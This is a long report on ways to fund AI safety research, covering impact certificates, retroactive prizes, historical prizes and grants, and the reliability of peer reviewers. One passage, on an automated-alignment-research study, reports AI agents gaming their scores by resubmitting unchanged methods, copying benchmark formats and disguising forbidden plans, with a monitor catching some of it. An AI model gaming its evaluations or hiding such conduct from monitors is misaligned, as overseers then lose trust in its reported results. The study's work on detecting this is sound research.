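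A new fund could earn trust by awarding recognition prizes for older work. These prizes can't cause work that is already done, but they might be worth the money if they persuade investors to accept smaller prizes later. A fund that never intends to pay for anything else wouldn't get this benefit.

### How impact certificates work

Impact certificates let investors support a researcher while she waits for a retroactive fund to pay for her work. In 2015 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, proposed buying certificates that represent good work already done. *Certificates of impact* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) advises sellers to set a price by considering the value of their project and how much they would accept to do something else equally valuable. *Why certificates?* compares buying a certificate to buying a car rather than a share in the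 company that makes it.

*Impact Markets*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a version with investors, similar to venture capital for charity. It might work as follows for the $100,000 project.

1. A fund announces that in three years it will buy certificates for finished research that has proved valuable.
2. The researcher publicly declares that she owns the certificate for her project. Buyers accept a certificate only if the people who did the work issued it and no second certificate exists for the same work.
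3. An investor pays her $100,000 for 80% of the certificate, and she keeps 20%.
4. She does the research. The investor can sell the share at any time to someone who is more optimistic or more patient.
5. If the project succeeds, the fund buys the whole certificate for $950,000. The investor receives $760,000 and the researcher $190,000. If the project fails, the certificate is worth nothing.

Suppose the project passes the accurate version of the milestone test after a year, which raises its chance of success to 50%. The investor's share is now worth about $287,500. An investor who needs cash can sell it, but the buyer will want a return of 15% a year for the two years that remain. Resale lets investors share the wait, but the fund still pays for a return over all three years.

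The company Optimism and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a similar arrangement for public goods. An online note on the proposal, *Retroactive public goods funding*, explains that people are often much surer of a project's value in hindsight. A "Results Oracle" would therefore commit to rewarding projects that had delivered value. In a simple version, experts would choose the most important projects. A version with tradable project tokens would let early supporters share the reward, much as certificates do.

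Supporters of certificates hope to save funders' time. If one project in ten succeeds, a fund can ignore the nine failures and leave investors to find good projects among people they know. But investors still have to vet all ten, and for technical alignment research the competent investors may well be the same few people grantmakers already consult. Certificates look more promising for small projects whose backers know the researcher personally and can judge her more easily than a foundation could.

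The fund also pays for work that would have happened anyway. A salaried academic who needed no investor can issue a certificate for the same kind of result and collect the same $950,000. If half the certificates the fund buys come from such people, it pays $1.9 million for each result it caused.

### Projects that may do harm

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, raised a more serious objection. A retroactive fund pays for good outcomes but can't charge for bad ones, so a disastrous project's certificate is worth nothing, the same as a useless project's.

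Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $10 million worth of good or $20 million worth of harm. Its expected value is minus $5 million. But its certificate will pay either $10 million or nothing, so investors expect $5 million on average. If they have to wait three years and want a 15% annual return, they will pay up to $3.3 million for it, even if they all think the project is a mistake. Speculators who bet against the certificate would lose money on average, because its price accurately reflects what the fund is expected to pay.

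Ofer and Cotton-Barratt think this matters most for work on risks to humanity's survival, where a project can publicise dangerous information, run a harmful outreach campaign or intensify competition between AI companies. Ordinary grants have a weaker form of the problem, since one overconfident grantmaker is enough to fund a bad project. On a certificate market, a project can be funded even if nobody believes it is a good idea, because investors only need to think that it might turn out well.

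Denis Drescher, a co-founder of the certificate platform Impact Markets, answered this type of criticism in a discussion of *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*. He proposed that retroactive funders never pay more than a project's expected value at the start. The example project had a negative expected value at that point, so its certificate would earn nothing even if the project turned out well.

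This rule works if everyone follows it, but it blocks some long shots that are well worth funding. A $100,000 project with a 10% chance of producing $5 million of value and no chance of harm has an expected value of $500,000, five times its cost. Under Drescher's rule the fund pays at most $500,000 for a success, so investors expect $50,000 at best and won't fund the project. The fund could instead pay $500,000 whether the project succeeds or fails. But it would then have to estimate the original odds of success, as a grantmaker does, and it would gain little from having waited.

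Those odds are also hard to estimate afterwards because, as Ofer and Cotton-Barratt point out, hindsight bias will make a lucky gamble look as if it had always been sensible. Investors need only one buyer to make this mistake. If ten funds each have a 5% chance of mistakenly approving the harmful project after it turns out well, and their mistakes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pay, so investors would still offer about $1.3 million for the certificate.

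The Impact Markets team also preferred to rely on screening. It ran its marketplace on its own server, so it could hide any certificate or shut the marketplace down. It wanted to focus on papers, articles and similar works with clear authors, and considered admitting sellers and investors by invitation only. Screening is less demanding than grantmaking, because screeners need to spot dangerous projects but don't have to rank the rest. Ofer replied that a successful, careful market might inspire careless imitators that nobody could shut down. That could happen, although the imitators would need to find funds willing to buy from them.

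Other commenters suggested making investors liable for harm. An investor could deposit money that the fund destroys if the project does damage. In the example, any deposit above $10 million would make the bad project unprofitable. But deposits also discourage good projects. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of doing $10 million of good and a 10% chance of doing $20 million of harm, so its expected value is $7 million. If the investors must deposit $20 million for three years and the deposit earns nothing, they need about $30.4 million back to make their 15% a year. They can expect only $27 million, even before subtracting the cost of the research, so they refuse.

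Insurance would tie up less money. An insurer that knew the odds would charge about $2 million plus its costs to cover the second project, and about $10 million to cover the first. Researchers would have to buy the policy before starting, when few of them are thinking about selling certificates. The insurer would also need to estimate the chance of harm, which is very hard for a kind of disaster that has never happened. If the disaster were large enough, the insurer would go bankrupt and the public would bear the rest of the loss.

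One commenter compared this with limited liability, the legal rule that company shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Societies accept that rule because it encourages new businesses, and the commenter asked why charitable projects should meet a stricter standard. Cotton-Barratt answered that a start-up usually grows if its product is good and stops if it's bad, and people can sue it. Someone who publishes a dangerous method can't withdraw it. The objection is therefore strong for outreach campaigns and for research that might speed up AI capabilities, but much weaker for a proof or a test suite that could at worst be useless.

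### Spending now or later

A funder also has to decide whether to buy research this year at all, by any method. Suppose money for safety research becomes useless once transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. If a funder earns a return *r* by waiting a year, and the chance that such AI arrives during that year is *h*, then waiting pays only if

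(1 + *r*) × (1 − *h*) > 1.

If a forecaster gives even odds of transformative AI within three years, at a constant yearly rate, *h* is about 21%, and the funder would need a return of 26% to justify waiting. With even odds within 25 years, *h* is 2.7%, and an ordinary 5% return is enough. The calculation leaves out much of what matters, but it shows why two funders with identical values and different forecasts might follow opposite policies.

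Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, has moved towards the shorter forecast for transformative AI. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, though this is uncertain, and that most of the work would be worth funding on longer forecasts too. A second argument for paying early is that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than money in two years. Coefficient Giving also expects new donors to arrive, which makes early money relatively scarce.

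*We need unhobbled donors* argues similarly that organisations take years to earn the trust of policymakers and AI companies, and that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. This is convincing for institutions that will need a reputation in 2029, but weaker for a research project that could start at any time. Early giving also does little harm only if the funder can still tell good projects from bad, and Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations to spend faster.

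Retroactive funding could help donors who expect to be rich later, such as employees with shares they can't yet sell. These donors can promise to pay a prize in three years, and investors fund the work now. The donors gain if their shares grow by more than the 15% a year that investors demand. Investors who fear that the shares may collapse will ask for a larger prize.

### Cheaper research by AI

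The best argument for delay is that AI systems may soon do the research for much less money. If the cost of a task halves every year, a funder who waits a year can buy twice as much of it. On the short forecast above, with a 5% return, waiting a year is still worth about 1.67 times as much as spending now (1.05 × 0.79 × 2). This holds only for tasks that AI can do and whose results can still be used at a late stage.

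Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested automated researchers on such tasks in August. They built these agents from Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model made by Anthropic, where two of the three authors worked. Five agents at a time tried to rid a small language model of one fault, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

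The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed. A method that raised a model from 40% to 85% on a benchmark closed 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. Closing 90% of one gap and 10% of another gives 30%, while an ordinary average would give 50%. They disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept another benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten faults they studied, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

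They also paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, excluding the chips that trained the models. On average, the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours. At those rates, five agents would have cost $128 by then, while one human proposal cost up to $1,200.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The setup gave the agents an advantage. The humans had to submit one idea without testing it, while the agents learned from about 150 scored attempts, and the best of 150 noisy scores will be partly luck. The human figure is also an average over six researchers, and Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen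 and colleagues themselves treat the result as a case for dividing the work, with people building the benchmarks, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find.

Sixty hours of work by a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Training on that data closed 65% of the gap on an automated behaviour test, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. If this result holds up, much routine safety training will soon be cheap. But the test covered only the same ten faults, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

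Some agents cheated to raise their scores, even though they had no prize money to gain. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier result. Others copied the format of the benchmarks or disguised forbidden plans. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that future agents may hide it better.

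The study's largest limit is that every fault in it already had good benchmarks. An earlier version of the paper had a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later version restricts the claim to "well-characterized" faults. New or rare faults have no benchmark for agents to work on. Some faults may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, so each test would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than AI's other abilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

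Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, concludes that funders should stop paying for extra people to carry out experiments. He thinks the scarce skill is turning a vague worry into a precise question, and that AI is unlikely to replace human judgement in this within 18 months. Similarly, in the Apollo author's experience, current models write code well but seem poor at having good ideas about alignment. Neither gives measurements, and the August study gives some reason for doubt, since agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. But people had already chosen the faults and benchmarks in that study.

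*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* adds that a project too long for human researchers to finish may still be worth starting, because AI agents could complete it in a couple of years. The AI companies that control most of those agents would have to take the idea seriously, so the researchers need to spend part of their time persuading them. This favours giving grants now to people who define problems and build tests, and paying for the experiments later.

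Falling costs also make it risky to fix the size of a prize years ahead. If agents cut the cost of the $100,000 project to $5,000, investors would need a prize of only $38,000. A foundation that had promised $760,000 would then pay twenty times what was needed. The high prize would attract many more entries, but perhaps few new ideas. In work on sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed relied on the same published technique.

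## Historical records of prizes and grants in other sciences

In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. To earn the full sum, a method had to be accurate to within half a degree and "practicable and useful". After decades of experiments, the clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s with a watch that kept good time on a rolling ship. He received half the money in 1765 and most of the rest in 1773, when he was 80. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, call the dispute over the prize's conditions acrimonious.

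Harrison's watch met the accuracy requirement, which was easy to measure. But the judges suspected that its accuracy might be luck, and they wanted proof that other makers could copy the watch. This was sensible, because the navy needed many watches, but the rules hadn't clearly required it. A prize for a lie detector could go wrong in the same way if the rules specify only an accuracy and the judges later decide that other laboratories must be able to reproduce the result.

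Nobody can tell from a single case how much sooner the watch arrived because of the reward. Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that runs prizes, credits the reward with critical advances in navigation, but the economic historian Zorina Khan, in *Inventing Prizes*, lists the case among potentially misleading case studies.

### Medals and money for farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society of England left a much better record, because it held competitions at 98 annual shows between 1839 and 1939. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas collected 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from its archives and matched them with British patents. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a literature review by Rethink Priorities, found no other study that tried to establish whether inducement prizes cause more innovation.

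The Society published its list of prizes a year ahead, and its engineers then tested the machines, running reapers through standing crops and measuring the force each plough needed. If no machine was good enough, they withheld the prize. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal offered for a sheaf-binding machine, and a year later they gave it to an improved model by the American inventor Cyrus McCormick.

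In 1878 the trials cost the Society about £2,000 a year. It offered between five and ten awards a year, and a typical cash prize was around £50, so it probably spent at least four times as much on the trials as on prizes.

Brunt and colleagues asked whether a type of machine attracted more entries and patents in years when the Society offered more prizes for it. Such a link could arise because the Society chose types that inventors were already working on. The best evidence therefore comes from 1856 to 1872, when the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a three-year cycle it had fixed in 1855. Inventors' ideas are unlikely to have followed the same cycle.

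| Change in the Society's offer | Entries, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–1872 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | 7% more | less than 1% more |
| One more medal of any kind | 12% more | 8% more |
| One more gold medal | 53% more | 12–16% more |

Owners had to pay £50 to keep a patent in force after three years, so the number of patents they paid to keep is a rough measure of quality. An extra medal also raised that number by 18%. Doubling the number of cash prizes while keeping their average value the same brought in 23% more entries, but raising the average value brought in slightly fewer.

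Winners had good reason to prefer medals. The cash covered only about a third of the price of one machine, while the Society's approval helped a manufacturer sell hundreds. Safety researchers don't sell machines, so a medal would have to lead to a job or a grant instead. That could work only if employers and funders trusted the judges, and the judges of a new prize would need time to earn that trust.

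The study also bears on the worry that a prize merely diverts people from other work. Brunt and colleagues found no sign that inventors switched to the types of machine that were eligible for prizes. Gold medals were also associated with more patents from inventors who never entered the competitions, perhaps because they learned from the prize list what farmers needed. The 2011 text concludes that diversion can't explain the increase. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement prizes and innovation*, say more cautiously that diversion explains part of the increase.

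These numbers should be read with caution. Over the whole century the prizes had no detectable effect on patents, and some of the medal results weaken when the analysis includes the prize money on offer. Inventors also had a reason to patent a machine before showing it in public, so some of the extra patents may reflect this precaution rather than more invention.

The Royal Society of Arts, which gave prizes for inventions of many kinds, had less success. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand of its awards between 1750 and 1850, found that inventors with something valuable to sell typically patented it and ignored the prizes. At first the society refused to reward patented inventions, so it had little to offer these inventors. The agricultural society let inventors have both a patent and a prize. In AI safety the main rival to a prize is probably a salary, and a prize that people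 can't combine with their jobs may attract mostly those without a good job offer.

### Modern technology prizes

The best-known modern example is the $10 million X Prize for private spaceflight, won in 2004. According to Brunt and colleagues, 26 teams spent more than $100 million in total trying to win it. Supporters of prizes call this leverage. Rethink Priorities' reviewers guess that a large inducement prize typically attracts two to ten times its value in private money, though they had not checked the figures behind the guess and suspect that researchers write mostly about successful prizes.

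Leverage helps a safety funder only if the money entrants spend would otherwise have gone to something less useful. Some of the spaceflight money came from sponsors who wanted publicity. If entrants in a safety contest pay with their own savings, or with grants meant for other safety work, the field is spending its own money on the contest.

The review also describes work by Sigurdson (2021) on the Grand Challenge of 2005, a desert race for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. He compared participants with similar scientists who did not take part, using data on more than 1,600 people. In the ten years after the race, participants had 31% more distinct co-authors a year and were more likely to write with people from other disciplines. This is encouraging for a young field that wants to recruit outsiders. However, the evidence covers only collaboration, and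 participants may already have been unusually sociable before they entered.

Nesta, a British innovation charity, found that researchers who study prizes rarely test whether the innovation would have happened without the prize.

### Did the vaccine commitment speed anything up?

The $1.5 billion vaccine pledge that Kremer and Williams cited is an advance market commitment, a promise to pay for each unit of a product that people use. NBER's *Price Guarantee Spurred Vaccine Development for Poor Nations* recounts that five countries and the Gates Foundation made the pledge in 2007 to fight pneumococcus, a bacterium then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Donors topped up the price of the vaccine, and manufacturers accepted a cap on what they could charge.

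An advance market commitment protects a company from a buyer who waits until the vaccine exists and then pushes the price down close to the cost of production. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) models this problem and finds that the best design depends greatly on how far along the vaccine is in development.

*Advance Market Commitments*, a separate review of the results by Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), reports that companies have developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children have received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Dividing the pledge by that estimate gives about $2,100 per life, but the estimate includes lives saved by any vaccinations that would have happened without the commitment. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* cites another estimate of $4,722 per child saved, which critics consider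 poor value compared with other vaccine programmes.

The same review argues that the pilot only expanded production of a vaccine that already existed, so it can't show whether a commitment would speed up research. The pilot may have sped up delivery, since coverage rose faster than it did for rotavirus vaccines, which had no such commitment. But this compares only two products, and manufacturers could have found one easier to make or sell for reasons unrelated to the pledge. *Unjournal Evals*, which collects public reviews of the paper by Kremer and his co-authors, says the estimates still need obvious robustness checks.

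On this evidence, a purchase commitment looks more suitable for a finished safety tool that developers are slow to adopt than for an open question in alignment.

### Rewards for work already done

There is some evidence that recognition prizes influence what other researchers work on. The Rethink Priorities review gives most weight to a study by Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), which covers 405 scientific prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. The study compared topics whose researchers won prizes with similar topics whose researchers didn't. Five to ten years later, the prizewinners' topics had 40% more publications and 37% more newcomers than the comparison topics.

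These effects are large for what is often a small amount of money, but the prizes may not have caused all of the difference. Prize committees know their fields, and they may honour a topic because they can see it is about to grow. Matching topics on their past growth can't fully remove this problem.

Some of the extra attention may also be diverted from neighbouring work. Another study in the review found that researchers working close to a prizewinner lost citations, except in fields that had few citations to begin with. A prize for one approach to interpretability could likewise reduce citations of rival approaches, which would matter if the committee had picked the wrong one.

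A new prize can become prestigious within a few decades. *The "Missing Nobels"* (Gaule, 2026) screened about 2,700 international prizes and ranked the 99 most prestigious, using expert surveys, news coverage and prize money, among other measures. A third of the 99 were first given after 2000. Computer science has few top prizes for its size, so there may be room for one in AI safety. However, the ranking includes only prizes that succeeded, so it doesn't show how many new prizes remained obscure.

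### Why science moved from prizes to grants

In the eighteenth century, prizes were a common way to pay for basic research and grants were rare. Grants have since mostly replaced prizes, which is odd if prizes work. Historians of science tend to say this happened because grants were better. *Patterns of Patronage* (Hanson, 1998) tested another explanation, that some patrons prefer grants and those patrons became more common.

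One analysis of a historian's survey of 135 scientific societies counted prizes and medals as payment for results, and salaries, pensions and expeditions as payment for effort. Thirty-two societies paid only for results. Five paid only for effort, and all five had support from a government above the local level.

Hanson then built a statistical model from these patterns and applied it to modern conditions. He imagined a purely scientific body whose only patron is a national or regional government not headed by a single ruler. If such a body pays for anything, the model gives an 83% chance that it pays only for effort. With a private patron instead, the chance is 4.5%.

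His explanation for the pattern is that grants gave the leaders of scientific societies more freedom over other people's money, and that governments were perhaps less able than private donors to resist those leaders. In 1831 the founder of the British Association for the Advancement of Science announced prize competitions, but the association's leaders set up grants instead, and most of the money went repeatedly to the same ten insiders. In Paris, Baron Montyon's will of 1820 endowed two very large prizes, one for making industrial processes healthier and one for improving medicine or surgery. The Academy of Sciences got royal permission to depart from the will and spent the money on its journal, awards for past work, and grants.

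The historical examples are good, but the statistical evidence is weak. The evidence that government patrons had an effect depends heavily on the five societies that paid only for effort. The model classified 59 of 91 societies (65%) correctly, while guessing that every society paid for neither results nor effort would have been right for 61% of the full 135. Hanson also had to assume that patrons influenced how societies spent money, though a society's spending habits could instead have attracted a certain kind of patron.

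The rival explanation is that science changed. Laboratory equipment became expensive, and more researchers depended on their work for a living, so they needed money up front. *Scientific Grant Funding*, a review of research on grants, argues that grants are probably the most effective way to support early, exploratory science, whose results nobody can describe in advance. Hanson's own data partly support this, because societies that concentrated on science were less likely to pay only for results.

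AI safety funding does not fit Hanson's model well. Much of the money comes from private donors, who should favour prizes according to the model but mostly give grants. Perhaps the work suits grants, as the rival explanation suggests. Or perhaps a large modern foundation behaves like an old scientific society, with professional staff who value their freedom to choose. Both could easily be true. A funder who suspects the second explanation can publish its reasons for each grant and check how often the same people receive grants.

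### How well grants have worked

American medical research offers evidence on how the terms of a grant affect the work. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds scientists for years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failures. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically funds a defined project and is less tolerant of failure at renewal. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared Hughes investigators with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The Hughes investigators published nearly twice as many papers among the most cited 1%. They also published more flops, which is to be expected when scientists take risks.

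The Institute chooses its investigators carefully and gives them a lot of money, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of patience. Prestige probably explains little of the result. The Rethink Priorities review cites a later study in which becoming a Hughes investigator brought only a small and brief rise in citations. For alignment theory, where most ideas fail, the finding is a reason to be careful with the milestone payments described in the previous section, because a researcher who must pass a test after a year will tend to choose an idea that can pass in that time.

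Patient funders still have to choose the right people. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, tested whether NIH review panels could do this, using more than 130,000 grants from 1980 to 2008. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after controlling for the applicant's record. The panels therefore knew something about the proposals that they could not have learned from a list of the applicant's past papers.

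The main gap in this evidence is that nobody observed what rejected applicants would have done with the money. Citations also measure what scientists in the field like, and panels consist of those scientists' peers. In a young field whose members may make the same mistakes, a panel could predict citations well and still miss the work that matters.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, had a better comparison group. The US government ranked small companies that applied for energy research grants and funded those above a cut-off. Howell compared companies just above the line with those just below it, which were presumably much alike. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, and also increased its patents and revenue. The effect was largest for companies short of money. Later grants of around $1 million had far smaller effects.

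Howell credits the prototypes that the early money paid for, which showed investors that a technology worked. A small grant could do the same for Lena, because a funder would learn much more from her first working detector than from her proposal. But the energy companies went on to raise money from investors who expected a profit, while a successful safety project may only be able to turn to another grantmaker. A funder that makes many small grants therefore also needs a plan for the ones that succeed.

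### What carries over to AI safety

Prizes have the best record where the goal is clear but the method isn't. The agricultural society's engineers could try all the ploughs in the same field and pick the best, so the society didn't need to define a perfect plough. Safety funders can sometimes do the same, for instance by running every lie detector on the same hidden models. They can't do this for methods meant for future systems, because there is nothing yet to test them on.

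A prize also needs many people who are able to compete for it. Any blacksmith with a good idea could enter a plough, and today plenty of programmers could look for flaws in a published detector. Far fewer people can contribute to alignment theory. The closest precedent for a prize in that field may be the Millennium Prizes, which since 2000 have offered $1 million for each of seven problems in mathematics. In a quick 2022 study, Rethink Priorities guessed that these had attracted about 7 million hours of work, and that a well-run alignment prize might attract a fortieth of that, or 175,000 hours. A $100 million prize would then cost about $570 per hour of research if someone won it, nearly four times the $150 an hour that Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid safety researchers in their 2026 experiment. The guess could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the Millennium problems were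 already famous.

Low entry costs are the hardest feature of these prizes to reproduce in AI safety. The agricultural society charged outsiders five shillings to enter, and most of them brought machines that they hoped to sell anyway and could still sell if they lost. A team that loses a safety contest has a method that nobody will buy, and possibly a large computing bill. The society could therefore attract thousands of entries with medals and a little cash, but a safety funder who wants costly work from outsiders will probably have to pay some of the losers too, or give grants to promising entrants before the contest begins.

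## Experiments on how well reviewers, forecasters and AI models judge research

It is easier to measure whether judges of research agree than whether they are right. An experimenter can measure agreement by giving the same work to two sets of judges and comparing their verdicts. If the verdicts differ, some of the judges must be wrong, but they could all be wrong even if they agree. Checking whether they were right requires waiting years and then choosing a measure of success.

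### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has twice compared two committees' decisions on the same papers. In 2014, its chairs sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that, of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%.

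*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021, with 882 papers and reviewers who didn't know about the experiment. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. On average they accepted 22.7% of the papers. If they had accepted that share at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), so they disagreed about a third less often than they would have by chance. These figures treat the committees as agreeing on 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%, compared with 38.7% by chance.

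Many of the disagreements between the two committees involved borderline papers. If a narrow rejection and a narrow acceptance count as the same verdict, the disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

The share of winners that a second jury would also have picked matters more for a prize. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated this share for several levels of selectivity.

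| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Share the other committee would reject | Share by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or spotlights | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All except borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| The committees' actual choices | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Actual choices plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

One committee chose 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. About one would be expected to overlap by chance. Choosing a handful of prize winners is more like choosing papers for talks or spotlights than like deciding which papers to accept. The conference organisers also considered how many people a talk would interest, which probably made the choice more subjective, but a prize jury might well do the same.

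Reviewers also disagreed about which papers might do harm. One committee flagged 23 papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, with three in common. This is discouraging for certificate markets that are meant to screen out dangerous projects. However, reviewers were unsure what they were supposed to flag, so clearer rules would presumably help.

Authors were poor judges of their own papers too. In a survey at the same conference, the median author put the chance of acceptance at about 70%, nearly three times the actual rate. Co-authors disagreed on the relative merits of their joint papers about a third of the time. Many weak teams may therefore enter a prize contest thinking they are strong.

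### How much of a score is opinion

Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score into three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in a paper, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. They estimated the variances at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Correcting for harsh and generous reviewers therefore removes only about 9% of the variation, and about half of the rest is opinion that other reviewers don't share.

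Opinion may account for an even larger share of the scores. If half of each corrected score reflected shared quality, the average scores of two three-reviewer committees should correlate at about 0.75, but the measured correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence treat this as consistent with their model, but they compare it with the 0.50 that the model predicts for two single reviewers. A correlation of 0.55 between averages of three implies only about 0.29 between single reviewers. Reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers, which may have made their scores more alike than independent scores would be.

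A funder can add reviewers, but each one helps less than the one before. The correlation should rise from 0.55 for panels of three to about 0.71 for panels of six and 0.83 for panels of twelve. In alignment theory it may be hard to find twelve qualified reviewers who have no stake in the answer.

### Whether the judges were right

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers that they traced, it was 0.22. One rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

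That conclusion is a little too strong. The accepted papers had all passed a cut-off, so their scores covered a narrow range, which tends to make any correlation small. Citations also measure attention. A proof that rules out a tempting approach to alignment might save years of work but get few citations.

Reviewers' answers to other questions correlated better with the citations of accepted papers. A yes-or-no judgement of whether a paper might have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16, and reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had the highest, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use. A prize jury could collect all three scores with almost no extra work.

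### Reviewers of grant proposals

Grant reviewers have less information, since the work doesn't exist yet. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, imitated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement between reviewers on the applications' scores or on their strengths and weaknesses. However, all 25 applications had eventually won funding, and the reviewers might have agreed much more if the set had included some hopeless ones.

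Studies with a wider range of proposals do find some agreement. They often report an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the proposals rather than from the reviewers. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and one means perfect agreement. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 for 23,414 ratings at the Austrian Science Fund. The NeurIPS figure of about 0.29 for single reviewers falls within the National Science Foundation's range, so reading finished papers rather than proposals doesn't seem to have helped those reviewers agree.

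Like NeurIPS reviewers, grant reviewers agree more easily on what to reject than on what to accept. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see which factors were linked to agreement between reviewers. These included the reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, the research area and the depth of the review. Several had a statistically significant link to agreement, but most of the effects were small, so choosing reviewers more carefully may do little to reduce disagreement.

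Expertise can also bias scores downward. In *Looking across and looking beyond the knowledge frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 142 evaluators to 15 proposals at a leading research university, producing 2,130 scores. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, and also to highly novel ones. Because assignment was random, the lower scores from specialists can't be explained by their choosing to review weaker proposals. But the specialists may have noticed real flaws that outsiders missed, and 15 proposals are a small sample.

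Both patterns could affect reviews of AI safety proposals. A foundation that sends an interpretability proposal to interpretability researchers and a governance proposal to generalists may get harsher reviews of the first, even if the two are equally good. The foundation could reduce this problem by sending every proposal to both specialists and outsiders.

### The case for drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the clearly weak proposals, perhaps accept a few outstanding ones, and pick from the rest at random. The Health Research Council of New Zealand and the British Academy have both drawn lots among proposals that passed a quality check.

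The strongest evidence for this comes from a reanalysis of the NIH grants that Li and Agha studied. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that the panels' scores predicted later results only among the top 2% of applications. Between the top 2% and the top 20%, the more successful of two grants had the better score only about 54% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. Most of the agency's difficult decisions fall in this range, because funders like the NIH typically set their funding cutoff between the top 10% and the top 20%.

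A lottery would save the hours that reviewers spend ranking nearly indistinguishable proposals. It would also make errors less consistent. Cortes and Lawrence argue that when reviewers make errors, inconsistent ones can be better than consistent ones, which would shut out the same type of work every time. A researcher who loses a draw has less reason to give up on a good idea than one whose proposal reviewers confidently reject.

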